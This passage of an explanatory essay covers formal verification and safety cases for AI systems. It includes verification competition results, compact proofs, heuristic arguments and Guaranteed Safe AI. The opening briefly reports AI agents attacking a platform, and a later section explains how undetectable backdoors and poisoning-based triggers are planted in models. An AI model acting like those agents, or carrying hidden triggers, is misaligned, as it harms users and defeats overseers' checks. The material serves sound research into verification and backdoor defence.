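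The company went further in August 2026, after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it tested its safeguards and sought "more evidence of alignment". OpenAI also required its strictest security safeguards for all work involving its Astra models, which delayed many training and evaluation jobs until they met the new standard.

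A safety case for training has to cover a model that does not exist yet. Nobody can test its outputs or estimate its rare failures, so the argument must rest on containment and on predictions of what training will produce. OpenAI sought additional evidence from evaluations and smaller training runs. Such evidence supports the safety case for the larger run only if the relevant behaviour changes predictably with scale.

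## Proving properties of the finished network from its weights

Once training is over, the weights are fixed, and engineers can try to prove properties of that particular network regardless of how it was trained. In a composite argument, such a proof could replace the learning claim in line 1. If property P concerns only the network's outputs, the proof could also replace the agent theorem. A proof can cover every input in a region, whereas a test only measures an average over a distribution. It can't replace line 2, because the weights don't determine what happens in the warehouse around the robot.

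### Verifying a small network by hand

Suppose a network sets the parcel robot's braking force y from two sensor readings, x₁ and x₂, which each lie between 0 and 1:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ − h₂

The engineers want to prove that y is never negative. The simplest method, interval bounds, replaces each number with the range it could lie in. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so h₁ does too. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1. The output y therefore lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. This proves that the force never exceeds 2, but not that it is never negative. The lower bound is too low because it combines the lowest h₁, which requires both readings to be 0, with the highest h₂, which requires x₁ to be 1.

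Splitting the problem into two cases solves this. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and y = 2x₂. If x₁ < x₂, then h₂ = 0 and y = x₁ + x₂. Neither expression can be negative, so the proof is complete. But every ReLU whose input could have either sign may double the number of cases, so 300 such ReLUs could require 2^300 cases. The best tools therefore carry linear upper and lower bounds through the layers. These bounds are tighter than plain intervals, and the tools split a case only when its bounds are too loose to settle the question.

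### What current tools can prove

Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition, in which each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools and 24 benchmarks. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

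The networks had between a few hundred and 138 million parameters. The winner proved all 18 properties for the largest network, an image classifier. But these properties are local, so each proof shows only that the classifier's answer for one particular picture stays the same if certain pixels change slightly.

Transformers are harder to verify. The competition's image transformers had only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. Tools had to prove that a network's answer stays the same when each of a picture's 3,072 colour values changes by at most 1/255. Even if each value can only stay the same or move one step up or down, there are about 10^1466 possible pictures, too many to test. The winner proved 123 of 200 properties. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, but the organisers penalised it for ten answers on other benchmarks. The designers of the transformer benchmark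 also warn that it may not expose unsound tools.

The results for learned controllers are closer to what a composite argument needs. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 neurons, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Three tools settled all 186 problems under a time limit of less than two minutes per problem, and found that 47 of the properties were false. When researchers first verified these networks, some problems took days.

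A controller's safety depends on what happens over many steps, so researchers often train a second function, called a certificate, that marks a set of states as safe. The verifier must prove that no marked state breaks a safety constraint, and that the controller's next step from any marked state leads to another marked state. A system that starts in a marked state then stays safe forever. For example, if each step multiplies a robot's speed by 0.9 and adds at most 0.1 metres per second, a robot that starts at or below 1 metre per second never exceeds that speed. Such a proof avoids the compounding errors that weakened the bounds on imitation.

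Three tools settled all 12 certificate problems, which had between two and six state variables. Six certificates held and six failed. In another benchmark, tools had to prove that a controller stabilises a simulated quadrotor, a small aircraft with four propellers. Two tools settled all 80 problems and proved 68 of the properties, while no other tool proved any. The benchmark's designers replaced the quadrotor's equations with a small network trained to approximate its motion. The proofs therefore apply to a real aircraft only under the linking assumption that this approximation is good enough.

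For language, the competition had only two small classifiers, each with about 4,000 parameters. A larger model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier checks a box that contains the lists for several rewordings of the sentence. The property held for 418 of 1,080 boxes. A proof for a box does not cover the larger model or rewordings that fall outside the box.

Verifiers can also have bugs. The organisers penalised eight of the 13 tools at least once, including the winner. Many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, although computers round numbers when they run a network. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

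### Compact proofs

General-purpose tools don't use information about how a particular network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether reverse-engineering a network could make proofs about it shorter. They trained 151 small one-layer transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The transformers were right 99.92% of the time on average. The researchers aimed to prove a lower limit on each transformer's accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

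Each network's attention mechanism gives more weight to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and the network copies the number that gets the most weight. The last number gets about 93% of the attention in the list 60, 60, 60, 63, but only about 53% in the list 62, 62, 62, 63.

The shorter proofs use more of this explanation:

| Proof strategy | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
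|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Bound parts of the calculation separately, after moving averages between them | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without moving the averages | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Also replace one part with a simple approximation and bound its error crudely | 2 million | 0.0003% |

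The second strategy works because attention takes a weighted average. Suppose the list is 10, 25, 40, 7, where 40 is the largest number and 7 is the last. If the network is right when the only other number is 10, and also when it is 25, then it is right when both are present. Each case therefore involves only three numbers, so the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, however long the list is. Testing every possible list of ten numbers would take about 10^18 runs of the network.

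To shorten the proof further, Gross and colleagues had to find the worst case for different parts of the calculation separately, which can be far too pessimistic. Suppose one term is 10 when y = 0 and 0 when y = 1. A second term averages 0 when y = 0 and 10 when y = 1, and varies by up to 1 either side of its average. Their sum is never below 9, but adding their separate minimums gives a lower bound of −1. Moving the second term's average into the first term makes the first term always 10 and leaves a remainder of at least −1, which gives the correct lower bound of 9.

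Among proofs of the same length, the bounds were generally tighter for networks that matched the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends compact proofs as a test of explanations, since an explanation that omits something important gives a weak bound or needs a long proof. The proofs are less impressive as evidence of accuracy alone. Testing one of these networks on 10,000 random lists would typically show, with 95% confidence, that its accuracy is at least 98.7%. This bound is higher than any from the shorter proofs, but it has a 5% chance of being wrong.

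The main obstacle is the small, unexplained irregularities that remain in each of the network's matrices after its simple main pattern is accounted for. A proof has to allow for these irregularities combining in the worst possible way. For example, 100 errors of size 0.1, each either positive or negative, could add up to 10, but if their signs are random, the sum is typically about 1. If the right answer leads by 5, it will then almost always win, but the proof fails because it has to allow for an error of 10. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the bound became useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors do not build up across layers.

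Later work has extended the method to other small tasks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) covers networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the rotations and reflections of a square. A better explanation of these networks gave tighter bounds and shorter proofs than earlier explanations. Nobody can write such an explanation by hand for larger models, so *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) proposes starting from a crosscoder, a second network trained to break down a model's internal activity into simpler features. A general way of turning crosscoders into proofs would work for any model that has a crosscoder, but a formal proof for the attention mechanism is still future work.

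### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the work on compact proofs, has proposed a weaker standard than proof. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu study arguments that treat quantities as independent until someone finds a reason not to, so the arguments give a best estimate that can change.

Suppose a robot moves dangerously only when two neurons are active together, and each is active on 1% of inputs. These facts prove only that the danger arises on between 0% and 1% of inputs. If we presume the neurons are independent, the estimate is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. If an engineer notices that both neurons respond to the same sensor, and that the second is active half the time when the first is, the estimate rises to 0.5%. The first estimate was reasonable but 50 times too low, so the strength of such an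 argument depends on how thoroughly someone has looked for correlations between neurons.

This standard could handle the irregularities that defeat compact proofs, because it would estimate the sum of the 100 errors at about 1 instead of 10. It also doesn't require a person to understand the network. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) argues that short heuristic arguments may exist for large models even where short proofs do not. It suggests using these arguments to detect when a network produces a normal-looking output for an unusual reason.

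ARC has shown that such estimates can be more efficient than sampling in one simple setting. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average output of a plain layered network with random weights over random inputs, without running the network on any of them. For example, if a ReLU's input follows a standard bell curve, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. The average of 10,000 samples would typically be wrong by about 0.006. The method passes a description of the distribution of activations from layer to layer. It starts with averages and variances, and adds further quantities for more precision, such as how far the distribution departs from a bell curve.

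For a network of width n and a typical error of ε, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best method takes time proportional to n/ε² when ε is small enough, which is faster by a factor of n. In experiments with four hidden layers of width 256, it did better than sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. The advantage was larger for rarer events. Because the estimates have gradients, gradient descent could also directly reduce the probability of a rare failure.

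But these networks were untrained. Presuming independence works well in a random network because the weights really are independent. Training makes neurons depend on one another, and an estimate that misses one important dependency can be badly wrong. The theorem also requires polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, and an input distribution that someone can write down. In a composite argument, a heuristic estimate of a trained network's failure rate would be strong evidence for line 1, but it would not give the probability η that line 1 is false.

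### Undecidability and hidden triggers

Rice's theorem of 1953, which may seem to rule out verification, states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all computable functions have the property or none do. Suppose a tool could tell whether any given program ever opens a door. Someone could then take a program that never touches the door, add a final instruction to open it, and use the tool to find out whether the original program ever halts, which no algorithm can determine for every program.

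Rice's theorem does not rule out proofs about particular programs, and engineers can choose designs that are easier to prove things about. A network that makes one pass through its layers always halts, and on a computer it has only finitely many possible inputs, so its properties are decidable in principle, but deciding them can take too much computation. In one competition benchmark, logical formulas are converted into small ReLU networks that have a counterexample exactly when the formula can be true. A tool that was fast on every network could therefore solve an NP-hard problem quickly. Four tools solved all 100 formulas, which had up to 100 variables, so the worst case need not be typical. Rice's theorem matters more for an agent that can write and run its own programs.

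Cryptography limits what can be checked about a single network. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and colleagues show how a dishonest developer can hide a trigger that changes a classifier's answer. One construction works for any model and uses digital signatures, which are easy to check but infeasible to forge without a secret key. The classifier behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature, so someone without the key who can only run the classifier can't feasibly find the trigger. Another construction hides the backdoor even from someone with the weights and training data, but it works only for certain methods that learn by combining random features, and the developer has to tamper with the random numbers used to generate those features.

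The second result also limits what can be proved about honestly trained networks. A sound verifier never certifies that a backdoored network is free of triggers. If a fast verifier of this kind often certified honestly trained networks from the same training method, its answers would tell the two kinds apart, which is infeasible under the cryptographic assumptions. So for these methods, a fast, sound verifier that uses only the weights and data must fail to certify almost all honestly trained networks. Engineers could avoid this limit by using evidence that the weights do not contain, such as a public record of how the random numbers were chosen. They could also train networks to be easier to verify.

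*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a reason not to conclude that ordinary training hides such triggers by accident. It considers attackers who can influence training only through the labels on the examples. If training can learn a trigger's rule from these labels, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it through training either. In experiments with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, a backdoor that depended on one secret position in the input became recoverable as it became effective. When the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem, both the attacker and the defender did no better than chance.

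This is reassuring but limited, because Kaneko assumes that the defender already has examples of triggers, and the theorem covers recovering the rule but not detecting that one exists. An honestly trained network could still behave badly on inputs that are merely rare. If a model's behaviour depended on the input containing a valid digital signature, engineers who knew the rule still could not produce an input that meets it, as with the cryptographic hash.

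### Guaranteed Safe AI

Even a complete proof about a network's outputs doesn't establish what effects those outputs have. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes adding the missing parts explicitly. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in that model. Of the four lines, the verifier covers lines 1 and 3, the specification states P, and the claim that the real world fits the model is part of line 2.

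For the parcel robot, the specification could be that the robot always stops before anyone can touch it. The world model assumes that the robot moves at 1 metre per second, reacts within 0.1 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, and that people move at up to 2 metres per second in any direction. The robot then needs at most 0.6 seconds and 0.35 metres to stop. A person covers at most 1.2 metres in that time, so the robot is safe if it starts to brake whenever anyone comes within 1.55 metres. The verifier must prove that the network always starts to brake in that situation.

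Andrew Dickson has objected that nobody can model the physical world well enough for guarantees of this kind. In the example, if someone runs at 4 metres per second, they cover 2.4 metres before the robot stops, and the proof no longer applies. The camera might also miss a child behind a pallet. The problem is much greater for harms that depend on biology or society. Proving a new molecule harmless, for example, would require a model of the human body that nobody has.

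One reply, already part of the proposal, is that the world model needs only as much detail as the specification requires, and it can exaggerate the dangers. The robot's model contains no psychology, but it covers everything a person might do below the speed limit. This works well when a few physical limits are enough to establish safety. For an assistant that gives advice or writes software, a model that allowed every possible human reaction would probably be so pessimistic that the verifier could not approve anything.

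Another reply is to learn the world model from data and measure its error. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) points to research in which this error is measurable, and proposes agents that refine their model and their proofs together. But the required accuracy can be extreme. If the model's probabilities for what happens next are wrong by at most κ at every step, its estimate of the chance of an accident over H steps can be wrong by up to κ·H. With κ = 0.0001 and H = 1,000, that is 10 percentage points. Keeping this error to one in a million would require a κ of one in a billion in every situation the system might reach. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, adds that accurate predictions alone do not make a world model safe, because errors in observation, memory, planning or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions.

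Dickson's objection is therefore strong against a single guarantee for a general-purpose system acting freely in the world, but much weaker against guarantees for a machine in a controlled space. There, engineers can check a short list of physical assumptions and shut the machine down if any of them fails.

### Cheaper proofs and the right specification

AI is already making verification tools easier to develop. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote almost all of Vibecheck, the tool that came second in the 2026 competition, over two months. Vibecheck settled 3,108 problems, against 3,164 for the winner, and received no penalties. AI systems that are good at mathematics could also look for certificates, or work out how to turn an explanation of a network into a proof. People would not need to trust these systems, because a small, independent program can check their formal proofs.

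Better automated mathematics can find a short proof that people have missed, but it can't shorten a proof that has to be long. If the irregularities in a network have no short explanation, even a perfect mathematician has to check them one by one or accept a weaker bound. Fast proof search would not remove the cryptographic limits either, unless it also broke the cryptography.

A prover also can't check whether the specification is the right one. A network that always outputs zero satisfies the requirement that the braking force is never negative, but the robot never brakes. A robot that never moves satisfies the specification about people but delivers nothing. Engineers can repair these specifications, but they have no formal definition of what it means for an assistant to do what its users want. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes a similar distinction for interpretability,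 which can help verify and control a model's behaviour but does not specify what that behaviour should be. An AI could propose a specification, but people would still have to judge whether it captured what they meant.
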